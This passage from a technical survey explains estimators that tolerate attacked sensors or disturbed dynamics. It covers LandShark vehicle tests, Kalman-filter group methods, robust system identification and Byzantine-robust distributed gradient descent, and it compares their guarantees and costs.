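The tolerances also have to cover errors in the model. The controller should run every 20 milliseconds, but other programs on the same computer can delay it, and each sensor has its own clock. The encoders' sampling times vary by at most 0.1 milliseconds, while the GPS's vary by up to 125 milliseconds. If the vehicle accelerates in the meantime, a late reading looks like a wrong one. A disturbance to the vehicle's motion at the first step affects every later reading, so disturbances accumulate and α_i(t) grows along the window.

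The encoder tolerance of 0.1 m/s comes from a measurement error of 0.5% at a top speed of 20 m/s. Elsewhere the article gives the top speed as 20 miles per hour, or about 9 m/s, which would roughly halve this tolerance. The GPS tolerance matters more for the result.

### How large the error can be

Pajic, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation in the Presence of Noise*, prove a bound that extends the counting argument to any linear system. At most q sensors fail to fit the true state, and at most q fail to fit the estimate. Some set R of p − 2q sensors therefore fits both. Let O_R be the matrix that turns an initial state into the histories of the sensors in R. The two states then give histories that differ by at most twice the tolerance at every reading, which leads to

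‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 2 max_R ‖α_R‖ / s(O_R).

Here α_R lists all the tolerances for R, and s(O_R) is the smallest singular value of O_R, the shortest length O_R can give a unit vector. Sparse observability makes s(O_R) positive for every R, so the bound is finite. The bound is also proportional to the noise, so no attack, however large, can turn small noise into an unlimited error. But if some set of p − 2q sensors barely responds to one direction of the state, s(O_R) is tiny and the bound is too large to be useful.

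The computed error bound for the LandShark is 0.72 m/s, close to the 0.8 m/s that follows from a single set of readings. An error of that size is large at a walking pace of 1 m/s. Pajic and colleagues attribute most of the bound to the irregular timing of the GPS, so a better GPS receiver would reduce it more than better encoders would.

The 2017 calculation is more precise than the 2015 formula but takes much longer. It checks the extreme combinations of noise, which number 2,560 for a typical system with 10 states and five sensors and about 5.8 million for one with 20 states and 11 sensors. The 2015 formula needs five singular values in the first case and 11 in the second, one for each set.

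In simulations of 100 random systems with 10 states and five sensors, the largest error in 1,000 runs never exceeded about 20% of the 2017 bound. With 20 states and 11 sensors, it never exceeded 2%. The errors probably fell so far below the bound largely because the simulated attacks were random. For systems with up to three states, Pajic and colleagues constructed attacks that made the error equal the bound, assuming the attacker knew the full state and the uncorrupted readings.

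### The road test

The team drove the LandShark over uneven tiles and grass with a target speed of 1 m/s. They attacked each sensor in turn, mostly with false data that implied a speed of 4 m/s, and the vehicle still reached and held its target speed. When they replaced the resilient estimator with a simple one for five seconds, the vehicle could no longer hold its speed, and an attacker could have forced it to stop.

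These attacks were easy to reject because an encoder reading of 4 m/s is inconsistent with an uncorrupted GPS reading of at most 1.4 m/s, even allowing for both tolerances. The most damaging false reading is close to what noise could produce, as in the example with 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. The experiment therefore confirms that the software works on a real vehicle, but it does not test the bound of 0.72 m/s.

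Pajic and colleagues also wrote an assurance case, a structured argument that links the mathematical guarantee to the code on the vehicle. It includes machine-checked proofs that the controller receives the right sensor data and runs at the specified intervals. It relies on the assumption that the attacker controls at most one sensor. Connecting each sensor to the computer separately makes this assumption more plausible, but an attacker who gains access to a shared internal network could falsify the data from all three sensors.

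### The convex relaxation

For systems with many sensors, Pajic and colleagues replace the count of attacked sensors with a sum of vector lengths. The relaxed program minimises ‖e_1‖ + … + ‖e_p‖ subject to the same tolerances, where e_i is now the vector of attack values for sensor i over the window. This is the convex decoder of Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, modified to allow for noise, and standard solvers handle it efficiently.

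Let Δ be the error of the estimate, K the attacked set, h_i(Δ) the history that Δ would produce at sensor i, and σ the largest possible total length of the noise histories. Then

Σ_{i not in K} ‖h_i(Δ)‖ ≤ Σ_{i in K} ‖h_i(Δ)‖ + 2σ.

As with a fixed matrix, the gap in the ℓ1 condition then bounds the error. If the two sides of the condition differ by at least g for every vector of length one, then ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2σ/g.

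Pajic and colleagues derive a different explicit bound, which applies to far fewer systems. It holds only if the squared response of the unattacked sensors is more than qT² times that of the attacked ones in every direction. With two attacks and a window of ten readings, this takes more than 402 identical sensors, whereas five are enough for the ℓ1 condition.

They conclude from their bounds that the ℓ0 estimator is significantly more accurate. The bounds alone do not show this, because the ℓ1 bound can be loose. For one set of readings from the three speed sensors, g = 1 and σ = 0.6, so the ℓ1 bound is 1.2 m/s, but the actual worst error of the ℓ1 program is 0.8 m/s, the same as for the ℓ0 program.

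### Naming the attacked sensor

An accurate speed estimate does not show which sensor is under attack. Either program may include some ordinary noise in its estimate of the attack e_i, so a nonzero estimate does not prove that sensor i was attacked. Pajic and colleagues therefore calculate the largest possible error in the estimate of e_i, and flag sensor i only if the estimate's norm exceeds this threshold. The rule never flags an unattacked sensor, and it always detects an attack whose norm is more than twice the threshold.

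For one set of readings from the LandShark, the threshold for an encoder is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 m/s, so the rule is guaranteed to identify an attacked encoder only if the attack exceeds 2 m/s. For the GPS, the attack must exceed 3.2 m/s. The false reading of 4 m/s in the road test was 3 m/s too high, which is enough to guarantee identification of an attacked encoder but not of an attacked GPS. Smaller attacks may go unidentified, but their effect on the speed estimate stays within the bound.

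Identifying the attacked sensors can work better than this in practice. Shoukry and colleagues simulated a ground vehicle following a square path while an attacker added a sudden jump and then a steadily growing error to the data, and finally replayed old speed readings. Their satisfiability-based estimator recovered the state and identified the attacked sensors despite the noise.

### Random noise and groups of sensors

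A fixed tolerance suits errors with a known limit, such as those from an encoder's limited resolution. Gaussian noise has no limit, and a tolerance wide enough for its rare large values would let an attacker add errors that large at every time step. But the noise has known statistics, which an estimator can check over many readings. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues do this with Kalman filters in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015).

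A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the state. At each step it corrects its prediction in proportion to the residual, the difference between the actual and the predicted readings:

x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + L(y(t) − Cx̂(t)).

The matrix L, called the gain, depends on how noisy the sensors and the system are. With Gaussian noise and no attack, the filter achieves the smallest possible mean squared error in the long run. The method of Mishra and colleagues has three steps:

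1. Run a separate Kalman filter for every group of p − q sensors.
2. Over a long window, compare the average products of each group's residuals, including their squares, with the values expected without an attack. The designer can calculate these values in advance.
3. Use the estimate of any group whose residuals are no larger than expected, up to a small allowance.

At least one group contains no attacked sensor, and over a long enough window it almost certainly passes. A group with attacked sensors may also pass, but then the attack does little harm. For example, suppose three sensors measure one drifting number, and the drift per step and each sensor's noise have variance 1. A filter on two unattacked sensors has a mean squared error of about 1.37, and each sensor's mean squared residual is about 2.37. If an attacker adds a constant b to one of the two, the estimate shifts by b/2. This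 adds b²/4 to both the mean squared error and the unattacked sensor's mean squared residual. With an allowance of 0.1, such an attack passes only if it adds no more than 0.1 to the mean squared error.

Mishra and colleagues prove this for one unknown and any attack. Every group of p − q sensors contains an unattacked one, whose residual is a multiple of the estimation error plus the sensor's new noise. The attacker cannot predict that noise, so over a long window the noise does not cancel the error, and a large error must increase the residual. With several unknowns, one unattacked sensor may not respond to the whole state. The test then uses blocks of successive readings, and the p − 2q unattacked sensors in the group are enough if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

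### In what sense the error is optimal

An attacker can always remove the information from q sensors by making them report zeros. Even an estimator that knew which sensors were attacked could then do no better than a Kalman filter on the remaining p − q. That filter's error, when the attacker picks the q sensors whose loss increases the error most, is the minimum that any method must accept. Mishra and colleagues prove that, as the window grows, the average squared error of their method stays within any chosen distance of that minimum, with probability as close to one as desired.

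The method is optimal only against the worst choice of sensors. Without an attack, it still uses only p − q sensors, and in the example its mean squared error is 1.37, compared with 1.26 for a filter that uses all three. The guarantee applies to the error averaged over time, and averaging over a long window can mask a short burst of large errors, which matters for a moving vehicle. It also assumes that the designer knows the noise statistics, whereas the bounded-noise methods need only bounds on the noise.

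### A faster search

With 15 sensors and five attacks, there are 3,003 groups of ten sensors. To avoid testing them one by one, Mishra and colleagues use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false assignments meeting a list of logical constraints. Each sensor has a variable that is true if the sensor is attacked, and the first constraint allows at most q of these variables to be true.

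The solver proposes a set of attacked sensors, and the residual test checks the other ten. If they fail, at least one of them is attacked, but this rules out only that one group of ten. The algorithm therefore removes sensors from the group and repeats the test to find a smaller set that still fails. If a set of six fails, every group of ten that contains all six is ruled out, which is 126 of the 3,003 groups.

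In experiments with 50 states and 15 sensors, a third of them attacked, this search was about ten times faster than trying every group. But that timing excludes the filters, which Mishra and colleagues had already run for every group, so the experiment does not show a tenfold reduction in total computation.

### Bounded error without full observability

All the guarantees above require the state to be observable after any 2q sensors are removed. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (Nakahira and Mo, 2018) guarantees a bounded error under the minimum condition described earlier, which is that the state is detectable after any such removal. Detectability allows parts of the state to be unobservable if they decay to zero on their own.

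Their estimator also runs a filter for every group of p − q sensors, with a gain that makes the filter's error decay to zero when there is no attack or disturbance. A detector compares each group's residual with the largest one that ordinary disturbances could cause, and a final step combines the local estimates. Any two groups share at least p − 2q sensors. If both groups have small residuals, both estimates fit the shared sensors' readings, and detectability then limits how far apart the estimates can be. Since one of the groups has no attacked sensors, the estimate from every group that passes the detector is within a bounded distance of the true state.

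Friction slows the vehicle, so an error in its estimated speed shrinks even without a speed sensor, as long as the controller knows the motor force. Speed is therefore detectable without any sensors, but the estimate can still be poor. If friction removes a tenth of the speed per second and an unmodelled slope adds 0.3 m/s every second, the estimate can be wrong by 3 m/s. This error is bounded, but it makes the estimate useless for cruise control.

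An error in the position estimate does not decay over time. The encoders measure only how far the wheels have turned, so the GPS is the only sensor that measures absolute position, and an attack that shifts every GPS position by a kilometre cannot be detected. The three sensors can therefore protect the speed estimate but not the position estimate. The 14-bus grid had a similar weakness, because only one sensor fixed the absolute rotor angles. To keep the position error bounded when one sensor is attacked, the vehicle would need at least three sensors that measure absolute position.

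Nakahira and Mo measure disturbances and errors in several ways. In one, the disturbance has finite total energy, meaning that the sum of its squares over all time is finite. The total squared error is then finite too, so the error approaches zero even if the attack never stops.

### Filters that replace the window

A decoder that works on a window first estimates the state at the start of the window and then calculates the present state from it. Disturbances during the window make the result less accurate, which Nakahira and Mo cite as a drawback for real-time control. Splitting one filter into p local ones avoids this second step.

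The filter equation is linear, so each sensor's contribution can be tracked separately. Let L_i be column i of the gain, and let H = A − LC. Each local filter follows

x̂_i(t+1) = Hx̂_i(t) + L_i y_i(t),

and the sum of the p local estimates is the ordinary Kalman estimate. An attack on sensor i affects only x̂_i. If sensor i is honest and noise is absent, x̂_i(t) approaches G_i x(t), where G_i is a fixed matrix that solves G_i A = HG_i + L_i c_i. (The solution is unique if A and H have no eigenvalue in common.) The receiver can therefore look for the current state x̂ that minimises

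‖x̂_1(t) − G_1 x̂‖ + … + ‖x̂_p(t) − G_p x̂‖.

This has the same form as the convex decoder for histories, with G_i x̂ in place of h_i(x̂). Each local filter stores n numbers, the same as a window of n readings. But these numbers summarise the sensor's entire past, which averages out more noise, and the decoder recovers the current state from them directly.

The long memory is a disadvantage if the attacker moves between sensors. A window of T readings contains no attacked readings T steps after an attack ends. By contrast, if a local filter for a constant speed keeps 90% of its old value at each step and adds 10% of the new reading, a single false reading of a million distorts its estimate by more than 0.1 for over 130 steps.

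### Guarantees and costs compared

| Method | Noise | Condition on the system | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 with tolerances | bounded | 2q-sparse observable | error proportional to the noise limit | a mixed-integer program at each step |
| Convex relaxation | bounded | ℓ1 condition for histories | error proportional to the noise limit | a convex program at each step |
| Kalman filters on groups | Gaussian, with known statistics | 2q-sparse observable | average squared error close to the unavoidable worst case | one filter for every group of p − q sensors |
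| Detectors on groups | bounded in size or energy | detectable without any 2q sensors | bounded error | one filter for every group of p − q sensors |

For a vehicle with three sensors, every method in the table is computationally practical, and the choice depends mainly on what the designer knows about the noise. With 15 sensors, five of them attacked, the group methods need 3,003 filters, while a split filter needs 15 local filters and a convex program. Li and Mo's estimator, described earlier, combines local estimates in this way for systems with the eigenvalue structure it requires.

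Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these guarantees to more kinds of systems, but the trade-off remains. Gootzen and Chong's 2026 estimator covers a class of nonlinear systems, but the computation it needs grows as quickly as it does for the other group methods. In 2025, Tan, Ong and colleagues pursued the narrower goal of controllers that keep a system safe under attack with little computation. Mao and colleagues proved that reconstructing the state is NP-hard in general, even without noise, so a method that is fast on large systems has to rely on special structure, accept a weaker guarantee, or risk being slow in some cases.

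## Learning a system's equations from attacked trajectories

All the decoders for changing systems described so far require the matrix A, which carries the state from one time step to the next. Often nobody knows A in advance. *Exact Recovery for System Identification With More Corrupt Data Than Clean Data* (Yalcin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of blood sugar, which responds to insulin differently in each person. Control engineers use the term "system identification" for estimating A from a record of the system's behaviour.

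In its basic form, the system follows

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + d(t), for t = 0, …, T − 1.

The receiver records every state exactly, so the attacker acts only on the system itself, as with the attacked generators in the power grid. The vector d(t) is zero unless the attacker disturbs the system at time t. Here K is the set of time steps at which the attacker acts.

### The estimator

The receiver looks for the matrix Â that minimises the sum of the prediction errors,

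‖x(1) − Âx(0)‖ + … + ‖x(T) − Âx(T−1)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. Feng and Lavaei, in *Learning of Dynamical Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, analysed this estimator in 2021. The standard method, least squares, is as vulnerable to one large attack as an average. Without the squares, the influence of a step no longer grows with the size of d(t), but it still depends on the size of x(t).

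A variant measures each error by its ℓ1 norm and splits into n separate problems, one for each row of A. For row a_i, the equations x_i(t+1) = a_i·x(t) + d_i(t) have the form y = Cx + e, where the unknown vector is a_i and the rows of the measurement matrix C are the states x(0), …, x(T−1).

If the state is a single number, so is A, and each step suggests the value x(t+1)/x(t) for it. Because

|x(t+1) − Âx(t)| = |x(t)| · |x(t+1)/x(t) − Â|,

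the estimator returns a weighted median of these ratios, in which step t has weight |x(t)|.

### The condition on a trajectory

Moving from the true A to a candidate A + Z raises the prediction error from zero to ‖Zx(t)‖ at an unattacked step and lowers it by at most ‖Zx(t)‖ at an attacked one. As with fixed sensors, the true A is therefore the only minimiser if, for every nonzero matrix Z,

Σ_{t in K} ‖Zx(t)‖ < Σ_{t not in K} ‖Zx(t)‖.

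Feng, Yalcin and Lavaei (2022) call this a nullspace property, after the condition from compressed sensing, in a sequel with the same main title, *Learning of Dynamical Systems under Adversarial Attacks*. Unlike the ℓ1 condition for sensors, this property concerns only the set K that the attacker chose and the resulting trajectory.

Suppose that A = 0.5 and x(0) = 8, and the attacker adds 4 at each of the first two steps and then stops. The states are 8, 8, 8, 4, 2, 1. The first two ratios are 1, with a total weight of 16, and the other three are 0.5, with a total weight of 8 + 4 + 2 = 14, so the estimator returns 1. A longer record doesn't help, because the state keeps halving and the total weight of the unattacked steps never reaches 16. An ℓ0 decoder would return 0.5 after five steps, since three of the five ratios equal 0.5.

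### The attacker helps to choose the measurement matrix

With fixed sensors, an attack cannot change the matrix C. Here, an attack at time t corrupts one equation and also changes every later state, and therefore every later row of the measurement matrix. In the example, the attacks kept the state large during the attacked steps, so those steps had the most weight. Five identical thermometers would have had equal weight, so two false readings would have done no harm.

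The same effect can help the receiver. A large attack makes the next state large, which gives the next step a large weight, and the attacker may leave that step alone. If the state starts at zero, some disturbance is necessary, because without one the state stays at zero and every matrix fits the record. When Yalcin and colleagues simulated attacks with a probability of 0.001 per step, the estimator failed to recover A within 500 steps because the state moved too little.

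Standard compressed sensing results do not cover matrices whose rows depend on earlier errors, and the first guarantees for this case were weak. Feng and colleagues proved that their condition is likely to hold if the square of the number of attacks is below a constant times the number of unattacked steps. This allows attacks on the order of 100 out of 10,000 steps. They assume that the attacker follows a fixed linear rule and that random inputs and noise keep the state changing.

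### Attacks on every second step

Yalcin and colleagues prove that recovery succeeds even when an attacker disturbs exactly half of the steps with values of any size. The result assumes that the state is a single number with |A| < 1, that the attacks come at every second step, and that the system either starts at zero or has no attack at the first step.

The proof pairs each attacked step with the unattacked step just before it. The state shrinks by the factor |A| during the unattacked step, so the attacked step has less weight, and adding up the pairs gives the condition.

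With fixed measurements, an attacker who corrupts half of the readings can always make a second explanation fit equally well. The assumptions here rule out that second explanation. For example, the states 8, 4, 8, 4, 8 could come from A = 0.5 with attacks at the second and fourth steps, or from A = 2 with attacks at the first and third. The requirement |A| < 1 rules out A = 2.

The corresponding result for n state variables is more restrictive. Attacks must be at least n + 1 steps apart, each must move the state in every direction within n steps, and the eigenvalues of A must satisfy an inequality. Under these conditions, Yalcin and colleagues prove that the true A is a minimiser, but not that it is the only one.

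### Recovery when most steps are attacked

The condition above assumes that every attacked step favours the false candidate as much as possible. Whether it does depends on the direction of the attack, u(t) = d(t)/‖d(t)‖. For a small Z, the error at an attacked step changes from ‖d(t)‖ to about ‖d(t)‖ − u(t)·Zx(t), which may be larger or smaller. Because the sum of errors is convex, it is enough to compare A with nearby candidates. This gives a weaker condition: for every nonzero Z,

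Σ_{t in K} u(t)·Zx(t) < Σ_{t not in K} ‖Zx(t)‖.

*Exact Recovery Guarantees for Parameterized Non-linear System Identification Problem under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Yalcin and colleagues, 2024) proves that this condition guarantees recovery. Replacing < with ≤ gives a condition that holds exactly when the true A is among the minimisers. The paper also covers nonlinear systems of the form x(t+1) = Af(x(t)) + d(t), where f is a known list of functions, by replacing x(t) with f(x(t)) in the condition.

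Attacks in opposite directions can cancel in the sum on the left. In the following record, A is 0.5 and the attacker disturbs three of the five steps.

| Step | State x(t) | Attack d(t) | Next state | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | −6 | −2 | −0.25 | 8 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

The ratios above 0.5 have a total weight of 5, those below have 8, and the two correct ones have 10, so the weighted median is 0.5. The nullspace property fails because the attacked steps have a total weight of 13 and the others have 10. The property is therefore not necessary for recovery, although Feng and colleagues state that it is.

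If the attacker's directions are random, this cancellation becomes more complete as the record grows. Suppose the attacker disturbs 90% of the steps, the states have size about 1, and each attack is equally likely to push the ratio up or down. After 100 steps, the ten unattacked steps contribute about 10 to the right-hand side, while the 90 random signs typically add up to about √90 ≈ 9.5. After 10,000 steps, the unattacked steps contribute about 1,000, while the random signs typically add up to about 95.

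### A theorem and an experiment

Yalcin and colleagues turn this into a guarantee under the following assumptions:

- The attacker disturbs each step with probability ρ, independently of the other steps.
- The direction of each attack is uniformly random and independent of its length.
- The signed length has mean zero and rarely takes extreme values. It can depend on everything that has happened so far, but its standard deviation must stay within fixed limits.
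- The state starts at zero, and all singular values of A are below 1.

The estimator then recovers A exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, if T is at least a constant times

nR(n log(nR) + log(1/δ)).

The factor R depends mainly on ρ, on how variable the attack lengths are, and on how close the largest singular value is to 1. With these fixed, the required number of steps grows roughly like n² log n. As ρ approaches 1, R grows like 1/(1 − ρ)², so raising the share of attacked steps from 80% to 90% roughly quadruples the required number of steps. The theorem does not specify the constant, so it does not give the number of steps needed for a particular system.

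In their main experiment, Yalcin and colleagues generated ten random systems with five state variables and attacked them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The attack directions were uniformly random, and the lengths were normally distributed with a variance of at most 20. They re-solved the optimisation problem after every step. The estimator recovered A in these tests, but took longer when attacks were more likely. When they compared estimators at an attack probability of 0.7, the error of least squares levelled off above zero, while both versions of the unsquared estimator recovered A exactly. The version based on ordinary length needed fewer steps than the ℓ1 version.

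When attacks are very rare or very frequent, the estimator can need a long record, and a better analysis cannot remove this need. Zhang and colleagues construct a case with m unknowns in each row of A in which the estimator almost certainly has no unique answer if T < m/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). With 30 unknowns per row and 90% of steps attacked, the record must have at least 167 steps. The receiver learns from unattacked steps that start from a new state, and in this case only an attack can produce a new state. The useful steps are therefore the unattacked ones right after an attack. A step is of this kind with probability ρ(1 − ρ), which is small when ρ is near 0 or 1.

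### Why the one-half ceiling still stands

The one-half ceiling applies to an attacker who can make the false data consistent with one another. Such an attacker could add d(t) = A′x(t) at every attacked step, for some fixed matrix A′. Those steps would then follow A + A′ exactly, and if they were in the majority, the receiver would reasonably choose A + A′ over A. The theorem rules this out by requiring the attacks to have random directions. Different attacked steps then fit different matrices, while every unattacked step fits A.

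Yalcin and colleagues justify random directions by arguing that an attacker wants to stay hidden. Operators test their data for anomalies, and disturbances with a nonzero average would fail such a test. This argument is weaker when A is unknown, because the operator can't calculate the disturbances without it. An attacker may also care more about spoiling the estimate than about being noticed. In a later version of their paper on nonlinear systems, Zhang and colleagues call an attacker restricted to random directions semi-oblivious.

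The assumption matters in the insulin example. Yalcin and colleagues simulated a six-variable model in which insulin doses reach the body at unknown times, and their estimator recovered the model even with disturbances at 80% of the steps. But they drew the disturbances from the same symmetric distribution as before, whereas a real injection always adds insulin.

### Attacks in any direction

*Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* (Kim and Lavaei, 2024) weakens the assumption in two stages, using the ℓ1 version of the estimator. First, it requires only that each entry of an attack is equally likely to be positive or negative, given the past, though the sizes can differ between the two directions. In one simulation, attacks had sizes between 1 and 3 in one direction and between 10 and 20 in the other. Least squares and the estimator based on ordinary length both failed, but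 the ℓ1 version recovered A because, like a median, it responds only to the sign of each error. It needs on the order of n/(ρ(1 − ρ)²) steps, ignoring logarithms.

The next result drops the restriction on signs and requires ρ < 0.5 instead. The proof pairs each attack with an imaginary one of the opposite sign and almost zero size, at a step with no real attack. Together, the real and imaginary attacks have balanced signs and a total probability of 2ρ, which is below 1, so the first result applies. Removing the imaginary attacks can only help the estimator. The required number of steps becomes n/(ρ(1 − 2ρ)²), again ignoring logarithms and constants. This number is more than nine times as large at ρ = 0.47 as at ρ = 0.4.

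Their experiment fits this threshold. They used a random matrix A with largest singular value 0.95 and drew each entry of an attack from a normal distribution with variance 5 and a mean of 100 or 300, depending on the sign of the state. Almost every attack therefore pushed in the positive direction. The ℓ1 estimator recovered A when ρ was at most 0.47. Just below 0.5, its error alternated between zero and positive values, and at 0.5 it levelled off above zero.

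Even in this result, the attacker can't choose when to attack. In the earlier example with states 8, 8, 8, 4, 2, 1, two attacks misled the estimator permanently because the attacker stopped at the right moment. Under the random model, attacks keep recurring, and each must leave the next state spread over all directions on average. Unattacked steps with large states therefore keep occurring, and their total weight eventually exceeds that of the attacked steps.

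### Noise and hidden states

Ordinary noise at every step again rules out exact recovery. Feng and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of the total noise divided by the smallest singular value of the matrix of states. For a stable system with steady noise, the total noise grows like T but the singular value only like √T, so this bound gets worse as the record gets longer. *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes* (2026) analyses an estimator that squares small errors but not large ones. With suitable noise and no attacks, its error shrinks like 1/√T, the best possible rate. Under sparse attacks, its error stays below a constant but may not shrink to zero.

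The receiver may also see only part of the state. It can then predict each output from the last τ known inputs, but an attack at any of those τ steps can spoil the prediction. The chance of this is at most τρ, which stays below one half if ρ < 1/(2τ). *On the Sharp Input-Output Analysis of Nonlinear Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Kim, Fang and Lavaei, 2025) requires this limit and proves that the remaining error shrinks exponentially with τ and that no faster rate is possible. A longer history therefore gives a better model but tolerates fewer attacks. *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026) studies a constrained estimator meant to avoid this trade-off and work for any fixed ρ below 0.5.

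### When the records are false

The problem changes if the attacker falsifies the recorded states without affecting the system itself. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) study this case in *RobustLDS* for systems driven by random noise. A false record of x(t) corrupts two equations, the one that predicts x(t) and the one that uses x(t) to predict x(t+1). It also puts a false row into the measurement matrix, and all the results above require the receiver to know that matrix exactly.

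Their estimator discards pairs of records with very large entries and fits the remaining errors with a penalty that favours few corrupted times. The attacker must choose those times without seeing the states but can then write in any values. If A has k nonzero entries and the attacker falsifies a fraction ε of the records, the error is at most of the order of

√(k/T) + √(nε),

up to logarithms. The first term vanishes as the record gets longer, but the second does not. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi think that this rate is probably close to the best possible for estimating A and the false entries together, but not for estimating A alone.

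## Distributed optimisation with faulty agents

In all the cases so far, the receiver holds the measurements and looks for the x that fits them. If a data set is too large to move, or its owners want to keep it private, a central server can leave the data with p workers. Worker i has a cost function J_i(x), which measures how badly x fits its data, and the server tries to minimise the sum of the costs. If worker i has a thermometer reading y_i, for example, J_i(x) could be (x − y_i)²/2.

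In the usual method, gradient descent, the server sends its current estimate to the workers, each honest worker returns the gradient of its cost at that point, and the server takes a small step against the average gradient. At most q of the p workers are malicious and can return any vector. The goal is to minimise the sum of the honest workers' costs. Minimising the sum of all p costs would be pointless, because malicious workers can pretend to have any cost function.

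### Filters and bucketing

A single malicious worker can control the average, so most defences replace it with a filter, a rule that is less sensitive to extreme gradients:

- Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, picks the one gradient with the smallest total squared distance to its p − q − 2 nearest neighbours.
- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each entry separately.
- The trimmed mean drops the q largest and q smallest values of each entry and averages the rest.
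- The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. This is the convex decoder of Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi for sensors that all report the same vector.
- The norm filter drops the q longest gradients and adds up the rest. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression*, proposed it because it is cheap to compute.

Most of these rules work best when honest gradients are nearly equal. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, show that the rules can fail without any attack when honest workers hold different data. If 51 workers hold −1 and 50 hold 1, the mean is about −0.01, but Krum and both medians return −1.

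Their remedy, bucketing, shuffles the gradients, averages them in small groups and applies the filter to the group averages. With groups of two, about half of the averages in this example are 0, so the median is almost always 0. Averaging in groups of s reduces the typical squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of s. But one malicious worker corrupts its whole group's average. With 25 workers, five of them malicious, groups of two can raise the corrupted share of the filter's inputs from 20% to 38%.

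Karimireddy and colleagues tested this by training a network to recognise handwritten digits. In one experiment, all 20 workers were honest but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, five of 25 workers copied the gradients of one honest worker. The table gives the percentage of test digits the network classified correctly when workers held different data.

| Rule | Rare digits, no attack | Same, groups of two | Copying attack | Same, groups of two |
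|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |

A filter cannot distinguish the copied gradients from honest ones, because an honest worker computed them. The average does well only because copying is a mild attack.

### The error floor

Bucketing reduces the error but cannot always remove it. Suppose ten workers have loss functions (x − a_i)²/2, with a_i = 0 for eight of them and a_i = 10 for the other two. If all ten are honest, the sum of their losses is smallest at x = 2. If the last two are malicious and only pretend to have these losses, the sum over the eight honest workers is smallest at x = 0. The server receives the same information in both cases, so in at least one case its answer is at least 1 away from the correct minimiser.

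Karimireddy and colleagues turn this example into a general lower bound. Let δ be the share of malicious workers, and let ζ² bound the mean squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average. The honest average gradient is zero at an exact minimum, but for every algorithm there are costs for which its squared length at the final estimate is at least of the order of δζ². More rounds or more computation do not help, because the server lacks the information to tell the two cases apart. Filters with bucketing reach an error of this order, so a better filter could improve only the constant.

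If two thermometers out of ten gave false readings, they would do no harm, because the other eight would still show the same temperature. In the example with costs, however, the correct answer depends on which workers are honest.

### When exact recovery is possible

*Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2020) gives the condition for avoiding this error when the costs are convex and differentiable. A server can always exactly minimise the sum of the honest workers' costs if and only if every group of p − 2q honest workers has the same minimisers as all the honest workers together. Later papers call this condition 2f-redundancy, where f is the number of faulty agents, written q here.

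The condition implies that the honest workers share a minimiser. Let x* minimise the honest sum, and take two groups of p − 2q honest workers that are identical except that one contains worker i and the other contains worker j. The gradients in each group add up to zero at x*, so workers i and j must have the same gradient there. This holds for every honest pair, so all honest gradients are equal at x*. Since they add up to zero, each is zero.

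To see why smaller groups must not have extra minimisers, suppose some group of p − 2q honest workers has a common minimiser x† that does not minimise the whole honest sum. Of the other 2q workers, q are honest and q are malicious. If the malicious workers report costs that are smallest only at x†, the server cannot tell which set of q is honest. It would have to return x† if the workers reporting those costs were honest, but x† is wrong if they are malicious, so the server cannot guarantee a correct answer in both cases.

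Conversely, if the condition holds, the server can recover the solution by collecting all the cost functions and searching for a group of p − q workers in which one point minimises the summed cost of every subgroup of p − 2q workers. At least one of these subgroups is entirely honest, so that point is correct. The method is impractical for large p because there are too many groups to check.

For noiseless linear regression with one measurement per worker, redundancy reduces to the combinatorial condition. Worker i has the cost (y_i − c_i·x̂)²/2. Every honest cost is zero at the true x, and also at x + z if c_i·z = 0. A group of honest workers therefore has x as its only minimiser exactly when its rows c_i have rank n. If the honest measurements determine x, redundancy requires every p − 2q rows of C to have rank n, which is the combinatorial condition stated in terms of deleted rows. Liu,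 Gupta and Vaidya note the same equivalence with sparse observability in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021).

Redundancy avoids the error floor because the honest gradients all vanish at the same point. They may differ a lot when the estimate is poor, but the differences shrink to zero as the estimate improves. The example with ten workers is not redundant, since the minimum for six workers with a_i = 0 is at 0, while the minimum for all ten together is at 2.

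This limits what the lower bound implies for sensor networks. When each worker measures a different combination of a vector's entries, the honest workers' expected cost functions all have their minimum at the true vector, so the bound does not rule out exact recovery. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Convergence Rates for Online Distributed Linear Estimation with Adversarial Measurements*, nevertheless cite it as a reason why filters cannot in general recover the vector exactly in this setting. Whether a given filter does so is a separate question.

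### What filters achieve with redundant costs

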